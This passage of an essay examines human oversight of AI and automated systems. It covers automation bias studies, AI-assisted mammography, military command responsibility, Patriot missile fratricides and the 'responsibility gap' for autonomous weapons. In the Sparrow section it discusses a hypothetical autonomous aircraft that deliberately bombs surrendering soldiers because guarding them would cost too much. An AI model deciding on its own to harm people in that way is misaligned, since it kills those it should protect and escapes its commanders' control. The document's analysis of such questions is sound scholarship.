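To improve the accuracy of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, a reviewer must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one with a wrong one. For an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio must be more than 99. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chatbot rejected 20.2 percent of its wrong answers and 7.3 percent of its right ones, a ratio of 2.8. Reviewers like these would reduce the accuracy of any AI that is right more than about 73 percent of the time. The actual threshold is lower because some people who rejected a wrong answer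 gave another wrong one.

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel review task than the bird task. Creative tasks may be an exception. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between fixed options, but slightly better at producing text or images, although that gain could be due to chance.

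A supporter of human control can object that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because a pilot is in the cockpit for the rare disaster, and preventing one crash makes up for many small unnecessary interventions. That is a good reason to keep a pilot there if the pilot can recognise the disaster and has time to act, which is not always the case. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely, and Kahn still considers them responsible.

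People and AI can also combine their answers without one reviewing the other. The Max Planck Society, in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. But pooling diagnoses gives nobody the final say, so it is hardly the kind of control Shneiderman has in mind.

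### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can work well with AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, software first estimated the risk of cancer. Using the software's findings, one radiologist then read the mammograms at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk.

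According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who did not have cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, reports that radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do.

These percentages are the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either at screening or before the next one. According to the review, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening without it found 5.0. HealthDay (2026) reports that another 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, respectively, appeared between screenings. So screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of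 the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding cancers earlier can still be valuable, but the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent may overstate the benefit to patients.

The trial is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that AI helps people on average. It compared radiologists with and without AI but did not test AI alone, as another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did. According to the same systematic review, one radiologist with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer than the two radiologists. Adding a radiologist to AI seems to have increased the number of cancers found, though the margins of error overlap.

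### Why mammograms may be different

Radiologists found it hard to stay vigilant during screening long before AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in programmes like Germany's read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. The Swedish software showed radiologists which images needed the most attention. In a control room, by contrast, automation often makes it harder for the operator to stay vigilant because it leaves them with nothing to do.

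The radiologists also read every mammogram themselves, so they stayed involved and in practice. They never had to take over in an emergency, and the image did not change while they looked at it.

The software's advice was probably easier to check, too. A radiologist can look at a suspicious spot and judge it directly, but checking an AI's diagnosis of a complicated illness requires a doctor to repeat much of the reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, distinguishes these two kinds of task and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI points out things to look at. But the trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it cannot show which features mattered.

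Radiologists are also prone to automation bias. In an experiment with mammograms, radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when they received wrong recommendations from a decision-support system, which is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. The Swedish result shows that the software was right often enough to help overall, as the aid was in the flight simulator, but not that the radiologists would notice if the software started to fail.

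### Which remedies work?

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, in which 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Others were told they must verify every instruction from the aid. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and immediately told them whether they were right.

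| Remedy | Wrong advice followed without it | Wrong advice followed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias | 64% | 43% |
| Telling people that they must verify | 64% | 55% |
| Payment and immediate feedback | 80% | 58% |

Ordering people to verify the system's output had no reliable effect, and neither did prompting them on the screen or adding a second crew member. Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, where a wrong instruction gives them an occasion to remember their training. Nothing Skitka tried reduced errors of omission, where no alert comes to remind them.

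Payment and feedback also made people slightly more likely to follow correct advice, so they became better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment cannot show whether payment or feedback made the difference. Feedback is hard to provide in real work, since a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for a year or more.

Another idea is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. Cases with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. But the comparison was with radiologists who had no AI, so it does not show how much the order matters. In the aircraft experiment, everybody had to answer before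 receiving advice, and many still changed their answers.

Showing people how uncertain the machine is has helped little so far. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the aircraft experiment, describing the AI as still in testing, instead of extensively tested, reduced switching by less than two percentage points. People also cannot learn from such a warning which answers are wrong. More detailed ratings may be more useful. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which showing ratings on several factors instead of a single score helped.

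There is little direct evidence on whether planting errors keeps people alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and without payment and feedback people still rejected only 20 percent of its wrong answers. Planted errors are therefore unlikely to help unless people find out that they missed them.

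As a remedy for lost skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. For failures that happen within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought nobody should build a plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with Teslas, airliners and air defences such as the Patriot missile system, and also recommends training, along with better design and procedures.

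Shneiderman's principle suggests that making people responsible would be an easier remedy. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. In the hiring study, stressing to users that the final decision was their responsibility did not help either. These results are a problem for laws that rely on a responsible person to oversee a machine. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had never appeared.

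## How does responsibility work in a military chain of command?

Shneiderman especially wants his principle to apply to armed forces, which have long had to decide who is responsible when one person gives an order, another passes it on and a third carries it out hundreds of miles away. Their regulations put most of the responsibility on commanders, and courts have sentenced some commanders to prison or death for what their troops did.

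### Orders, reports and delegated authority

Each soldier has an immediate commander, who answers to a higher one. An American lieutenant typically commands a platoon of a few dozen soldiers, a captain commands the platoon's company, a lieutenant colonel commands the battalion, and so on up to the president. A general does not normally give orders directly to a private, because the officers in between would no longer know what their soldiers were doing.

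The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (Army Regulation 600-20, 2026) favours a simple and direct chain of command, so that orders arrive quickly and with little chance of misinterpretation. Staff and technical specialists may exchange reports and instructions outside the chain, provided these do not depart from command policy. When a commander dies, retires or is absent, the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit takes over, so that somebody is always in command.

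The central rule is that "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." They divide authority and responsibility among their subordinates and may hold each one responsible for their part, but they "still retain the overall responsibility". Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to protect a fuel depot, the lieutenant posts two guards, and thieves take the fuel while the guards are asleep. The guards are responsible for sleeping, the lieutenant for not checking on them, and the captain for the loss of the fuel.

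If delegation transferred responsibility, a commander could avoid blame for a dangerous job by giving it to somebody junior. The captain also keeps powers that affect the result, such as choosing the lieutenant, deciding how many soldiers to spare and inspecting the depot.

Canada's regulations for its armed forces have a similar rule. A commanding officer is responsible for the organisation and safety of the whole unit, but may largely decide how to distribute the work. The officer must keep general control and supervision of any duties given to others.

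Holding a commander responsible for everything seems to break the Delft engineers' rule that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority and ability to control. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship is in a collision caused by negligence. The Navy still relieves her of command. According to Filler, leaders lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision.

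This makes the rule fairer, because the captain did control how her crew trained and who stood watch. That reason does not apply to a captain who handled both well and was unlucky. But this is assigned responsibility, and the usual penalty is losing the job. A criminal conviction requires much more than proof that she was in command.

### Four kinds of responsibility

When soldiers break the laws of war, up to four parties may have to answer for it:

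- The *state* is responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation. The Hague Convention of 1907 established this rule, and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, repeats it. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first.
- A *commander who orders a crime* is guilty of it, even if the commander never touches a weapon.
- A *commander who fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes* can also be guilty, without having ordered them. This is command responsibility.
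- A *soldier* is responsible for crimes that he or she personally commits.

One event can involve all four. If a lieutenant orders his soldiers to shoot prisoners, they do it, and their colonel hears about it and does nothing, then the soldiers are guilty of the killings, the lieutenant of ordering them and the colonel of failing to act. Their state may also have to compensate the families.

An opinion piece in Military Times (2025) points out that responsible command has been a foundation of the legal privilege to take part in hostilities since the Hague Convention of 1899. Under this privilege, a soldier who kills an enemy in battle is not a murderer, but the soldier must belong to a force in which somebody answers for its conduct.

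### Why obeying an order is not a general defence

American soldiers must promptly carry out "the legal orders of their lawful seniors", so they have no duty to obey illegal ones. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, following orders did not free defendants from responsibility, though the judges could consider it as a reason for a lighter sentence.

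If obedience were a complete defence, one person at the top could take the legal blame for an entire army's crimes, and nobody below would have a legal reason to refuse. But a private under fire cannot stop to research the law, and an army in which everyone debated every order would not work. Soldiers also usually know less than the person giving the order; a pilot told that a building is an enemy headquarters, for example, often cannot check.

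Most modern rules compromise by asking how obvious the illegality was. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), an order excuses a war crime only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The soldier had a legal obligation to obey.
2. The soldier did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Germany's Soldiers' Act is similar. It forbids soldiers to obey an order that would involve committing a crime, but a soldier who obeys anyway is guilty only if he recognises that he is committing a crime, or if that is obvious from what he knows.

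Lieutenant William Calley's case shows that a superior's order does not always excuse a soldier. An American court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He said that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him to kill everyone there, which Medina denied. The appeal court held that it did not matter whether Medina had given the order, because a person of ordinary sense would know that an order to kill unarmed captives, including infants, was illegal.

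### General Yamashita's troops

Command responsibility is harder to justify than punishing people for their own acts or orders, because the commander neither committed nor ordered the crimes. The modern law developed largely from the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila in February 1945.

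The American prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his troops and so permitting them to commit atrocities. They did not have to show that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita replied that he had not known about them. He was in the mountains with poor communications, and the forces in Manila were mostly naval troops whom he had told to leave the city. In December 1945 a military commission sentenced him to death for failing to provide the control that the circumstances required. The commission never clearly stated whether he had known about the crimes.

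The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in February 1946. It did not review the evidence, but agreed that the law of war required a commander to take measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances" to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and then blamed him for losing control of his army. The United States hanged Yamashita later that month.

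Murphy's objection is the same one that Dekker and Billings raised about air traffic controllers and pilots. Later treaties have tried to address it by specifying what a commander must have known and been able to do to be held responsible.

### Effective control

A commander must first have had effective control of the people who committed the crime. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined this as the material ability to prevent or punish their conduct. Rank is evidence of effective control but is not enough, because a general whose orders nobody obeys does not have it. A militia leader may have effective control without any official rank.

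A commander's responsibility also depends on when he had control. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges decided, by three votes to two, that an officer could not be guilty of failing to punish crimes his soldiers had committed before he took command. If a commander leaves before learning about a massacre, there may then be no commander who can be held responsible for failing to punish it, even though his successor has the power to do so.

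### Knowledge or reason to know

The tests differ most over what the commander has to know. They also describe in different words what the commander must do:

| Rule | What the commander must have known | What the commander must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita case, 1945–46 | The commission left this unclear | Take measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | Take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime |
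| Rome Statute, Article 28, military commanders | Knew or should have known | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or refer it for investigation |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, civilian superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it | The same as military commanders |
| US Army regulation | Knew or should have known | Take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the crime |

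Suppose a colonel sends a company to a village and hears nothing from it for three days, during which its soldiers murder several people. If the colonel never asks for a report, he has no information that points to a crime, so he may not be guilty under Article 86. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar standard and held that a commander is not guilty merely for failing to look for information. But under the Rome Statute, a court could find that he should have asked. ICC judges held in 2009 that "should have known" requires commanders to take active steps to find out how their troops are behaving.

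Article 87 of Additional Protocol I narrows the difference by giving commanders duties before and after a crime. They must make sure that their soldiers know the law, prevent and suppress breaches, report them, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. The U.S. Army requires commanders to train soldiers in the laws of war, investigate suspected violations, and publish open-door policies so that soldiers can report problems. A commander who does all this is less likely to be unaware of a crime and has less excuse for being unaware of it.

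Armies have not always applied their own standards consistently. The United States hanged Yamashita without any clear finding that he knew about his troops' crimes. But when Captain Medina was tried in 1971 for the killings at My Lai, the judge instructed the jury that he could be guilty as a commander only if he actually knew what his soldiers were doing, and the jury acquitted him.

### Failure to prevent or punish

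A commander who knows about crimes is guilty only if he fails to do what he reasonably can to prevent or punish them. Before a crime, this may mean giving clear orders, removing a violent officer or withdrawing the unit. Afterwards, it means investigating and punishing the offenders, or sending the case to someone who can.

The Rome Statute also requires that the crimes happen "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. The Yugoslavia tribunal did not require this causal link. The requirement makes sense when a commander fails to prevent a crime, but failing to punish a murder cannot cause that murder and could only encourage later ones. Lawyers still disagree about how to read the phrase.

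The most important case on what a commander must do is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led the MLC, an armed movement. He sent its troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and pillaged between October 2002 and March 2003. In 2016 he became the first person the ICC convicted on the basis of command responsibility, and the judges sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

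The appeal judges reversed the conviction in 2018 by three votes to two. According to the International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority held that most of the individual crimes had never been properly part of the charges. That left one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. They also found seven errors in the trial judges' conclusion that Bemba had not done enough. The main ones were these:

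- The trial judges did not properly allow for the limits on a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where he depended on the local authorities to investigate.
- They found that he had not referred the allegations to those authorities, without addressing his argument that he had written to them.
- They blamed him for the poor results of inquiries, although a commander is not necessarily at fault when others carry out his measures badly.
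- They judged his measures against a large wave of alleged crimes, instead of the few that the prosecution had proved.

The dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They noted that Bemba could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. They also agreed with the trial judges that he had extensive power to stop the crimes, knew they were continuing and took only limited measures. They thought the majority had abandoned the usual practice of deferring to trial judges on matters of fact.

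Reactions to the judgment were also divided. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that it weakens the basis of command responsibility, and Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* calls the majority's explanations of two of the errors "problematic". A comment in the ICC Forum's *The Responsibility Question* defends the judgment as necessary for taking the commander's circumstances into account.

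The majority were right that a good order can fail through no fault of the person who gave it. But commanders could protect themselves by opening inquiries they expect to achieve nothing. A court can guard against this by asking what the commander did after learning that an inquiry had failed. In the two best-known cases, commanders' distance from their troops did not save Yamashita, who had lost contact with many of his, but it helped Bemba, who the trial judges found had known about the crimes.

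### Mission command

Commanders in most Western armies are responsible for more than they try to control. Under mission command, they tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them choose how. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose leaders found that battles changed faster than orders could travel.

For example, a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until six o'clock so that a convoy of wounded soldiers can cross the river. When the lieutenant arrives, the bridge has collapsed. Following the order literally would be pointless, but she knows its purpose, so she can find a shallow crossing a mile upstream and guard that instead. She does not need the captain's approval for the change, and the captain may be out of radio contact.

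Detailed instructions can be dangerous when conditions change quickly. The U.S. Army's *From Regulation to Reality*, which is about supplies, warns that strict rules can cause delays and "decision paralysis" at critical moments, and describes a shift towards telling commanders what they must accomplish. The drawback is that a commander may have to answer for a subordinate's decision that the commander would have forbidden.

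Armies can tolerate this partly because the lieutenant understands more than the words of her order. She knows without being told that she should not clear the crossing by shooting the farmers using it. If the captain orders her to, she can refuse. If she does it on her own initiative, a court can punish her, which gives her a reason to be careful. The captain can also get to know her judgment over months of training before trusting her with a bridge.

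None of these safeguards is perfect. Subordinates misunderstand what their commanders want, and a soldier who refuses an order risks a court-martial if the order was legal. But the safeguards give the captain reasons to expect acceptable choices from a lieutenant he is not watching. Filler applies the same rule to machines, arguing that commanders who delegate execution to a machine remain responsible. Unlike the lieutenant, however, a machine cannot be deterred by punishment.

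### An air strike on the wrong building

A hypothetical air strike shows how these rules work together. An air force wants to destroy a warehouse full of rockets. An intelligence analyst takes the coordinates from a two-year-old satellite image. Since then, the owners have moved the warehouse across the street and turned the old building into flats. A colonel approves the attack, and a pilot drops a guided bomb that hits the coordinates it was given, killing 12 residents.

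| Level | Assigned responsibility | When the person or state could be legally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Hit the approved target, and stop if it is clearly the wrong one | The pilot sees families on the balconies and attacks anyway |
| Analyst | Supply accurate, current information | The analyst neglects a required check, or knowingly supplies false coordinates |
| Colonel | Make sure of the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians | The colonel skips required checks, or approves the attack knowing that people live there |
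| General above the colonel | Provide staff, training and procedures, and investigate failures | The general knows that the colonel attacks civilians deliberately and does not act |
| State | Make its forces obey the laws of war | Its forces do not take feasible precautions, even if no individual is guilty of a crime |

If everybody honestly believed that the building was still a warehouse, probably nobody committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is generally a crime only if the attacker means to do it. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, so a colonel who knew that the image might be out of date and did not care could be at greater risk of conviction there. Simple carelessness is usually a matter for military discipline, where American soldiers can be punished for negligently failing to do their duty.

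The state has fewer excuses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If a newer image was available and nobody looked at it, the state may have broken that rule and may owe compensation. Some states, including the United States, have never ratified the protocol.

Under the Army's regulation, the general would be responsible for everything his command did, including the deaths of these 12 people. But command responsibility in criminal law applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the pilot, the analyst and the colonel are all innocent, there was no crime for the general to prevent or punish, even if he created the danger by cutting the staff who updated the images. Five parties identified through the chain of command can therefore owe an explanation for the deaths without any of them being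 guilty of a crime.

This is partly deliberate. If every fatal mistake were a crime, few people would agree to make decisions in a war, and those who did would have strong reasons to hide their errors. The arrangement is defensible if the other forms of responsibility work, so that someone investigates the strike, removes careless officers and compensates the families.

### Kunduz and Minab

Critics argue that these other forms often do not work, and their best-known example closely resembles the imaginary one. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

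US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, published its inquiry's findings in April 2016. The crew had meant to attack a Taliban-held building several hundred metres away. They had taken off early without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. After the aircraft moved to avoid a suspected missile, the crew entered the right coordinates, but the sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew then looked for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital. They sent its coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. Hospital staff telephoned during the attack, but the commanders understood the mistake only after the firing had ended.

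The inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the laws of war and their own rules of engagement. Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands and retraining, but nobody faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" usually applies to intentional acts. Médecins Sans Frontières replied that an attack does not have to be intentional to be a grave breach of the law, and called for an independent investigation, which never took place.

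The result supports part of each side's case. The inquiry found errors at several levels, and the military disciplined people as senior as a general, so the chain of command did not simply blame the crew. But a reprimand is a light penalty for helping to kill 42 people. The military's Central Command also investigated its own forces after Kunduz, whereas the independent NTSB investigates American air crashes.

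This conflict of interest looks worse in a more recent case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A US military investigation preliminarily found that American forces were responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), which put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children, though other counts vary.

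ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Central Command was trying to hit a Revolutionary Guards base near the school, but had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using this data shows that the US military failed to take all feasible precautions.

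OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that investigators planned to interview everyone involved in the strike, from planners and commanders to those who carried it out. Officials higher up made some of the relevant decisions. OPB also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such mistakes. He is politically responsible for the cuts, but they do not make him guilty of a crime someone else committed.

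The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which should have made it more independent. But members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, Egypt Independent reports. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Around then, President Trump said he had not read the report and had seen nothing to make him believe that the United States was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported his remarks, describes an "accountability vacuum" that has left the victims' families without resolution.

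The review was still unreleased in September, when Bloomberg described its findings. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises them as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Under the Army's rule that commanders answer for everything, officers would have been responsible for several of these failures, but the public could not find out who those officers were or whether anyone had disciplined them.

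## Who answers when a weapon or targeting system acts automatically?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is an air defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them by itself. Inquiries in both countries explained in detail what had gone wrong, and the US military punished nobody.

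### The Tornado over Kuwait

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and their screen showed one coming straight at them.

The British inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The battery sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

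The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. It did not divide up the blame, but it is fairly easy to work out who could have changed each one:

| What contributed | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq | The engineers and officers who set them |
| The rules of engagement did not protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified | The headquarters that issued them |
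| Training did not focus on identifying false alarms | Army trainers and commanders |
| The battery was working without its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States | The planners who deployed it |
| The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes | The battery and its headquarters |
| The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about | Its designers and maintainers |
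| Flight routes did not allow for the Patriots' positions | Allied air planners |
| Instructions for flying without a working transponder were misleading | The staff who wrote them |

US Central Command emphasised the Tornado's transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

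### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala, and a second battery then reported it too, but there was no missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The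 two reports may therefore have had the same cause, in which case the second did not confirm the first.

According to Central Command's summary, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge only said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot. A Patriot missile flew to the false track's location, searched for a target with its own sensor and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

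An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time. Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the findings. Central Command nevertheless decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

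These two aircraft accounted for 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither fixed the problem nor mentioned it in training. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992. Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, told SpaceNews that a Defense Science Board inquiry had confirmed that the system performed as designed. If so, the people who approved the design and decided how to use it have more to explain than the crews do.

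### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
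2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves. If the machine causes harm when the operator uses it correctly, the manufacturer is responsible. If the operator misuses it, the operator is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it causes.

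The third step does not fit the Patriot of 2003, because people had written its rules and could have read them. It better fits weapons that recognise targets with a neural network, even if the network stops learning before deployment. Engineers can test such a network on thousands of pictures, but they cannot extract a rule from it that predicts its output for the next one.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has these steps:

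1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this even to our enemies, as a sign that their lives matter.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if its choices went beyond what they could predict.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the more the weapon decides for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does.
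4. The machine cannot be responsible, since it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do. His conclusion applies only to machines that really choose, so it would not rule out mines or guided missiles. It also depends on the premise that, in a just war, someone must be responsible for each death. But people in an ordinary war can die through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves blame, as in the imaginary strike on the wrong building. Most people would call such a death a tragedy, but they would not conclude that it was wrong for the air force to have aircraft.

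### Three replies

The most common reply is that the commander answers for the decision to use the weapon. A commander who uses a predictable weapon knows what it will do, and one who uses an unpredictable weapon near civilians is reckless, so either can be blamed for that choice. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes a similar view from Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC): "The commander remains accountable."

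This reply works better for unreliable weapons than for reliable ones. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target once in 10,000 attacks and commanders have tested it thoroughly, so no single attack is reckless. Over 10,000 attacks, there is still a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake, and the commander on duty at the time will have done nothing different from the others. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such a death. They compare it to engineering, where a society decides how much risk to tolerate from a bridge and does not blame the engineer for a failure within that limit. Responsibility then lies with the people who set the limit and checked that the weapon met it.

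A second reply is that the state answers even if no individual does. But a state is normally responsible only if it breaks a rule, and an honest mistake after proper checks may not break one. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, therefore proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody has committed a crime. This would help the victims' families and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be responsible.

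Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders and civilian leaders who set the limits on a weapon's actions share responsibility for what it does. The Tornado inquiry shows that investigators can trace an automated failure to many human decisions. It also shows the weakness of sharing responsibility. Anyone responsible for one of the eight factors can point to the other seven, and in this case nobody was penalized.

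An inquiry also has to examine both a system's operators and its developer. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* describes how the ship's computer system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. An engineer at RCA, the system's developer, had pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

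### Why command responsibility fits poorly

A machine's actions alone do not trigger command responsibility, the seemingly obvious legal tool, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and a missile battery has neither in the legal sense.

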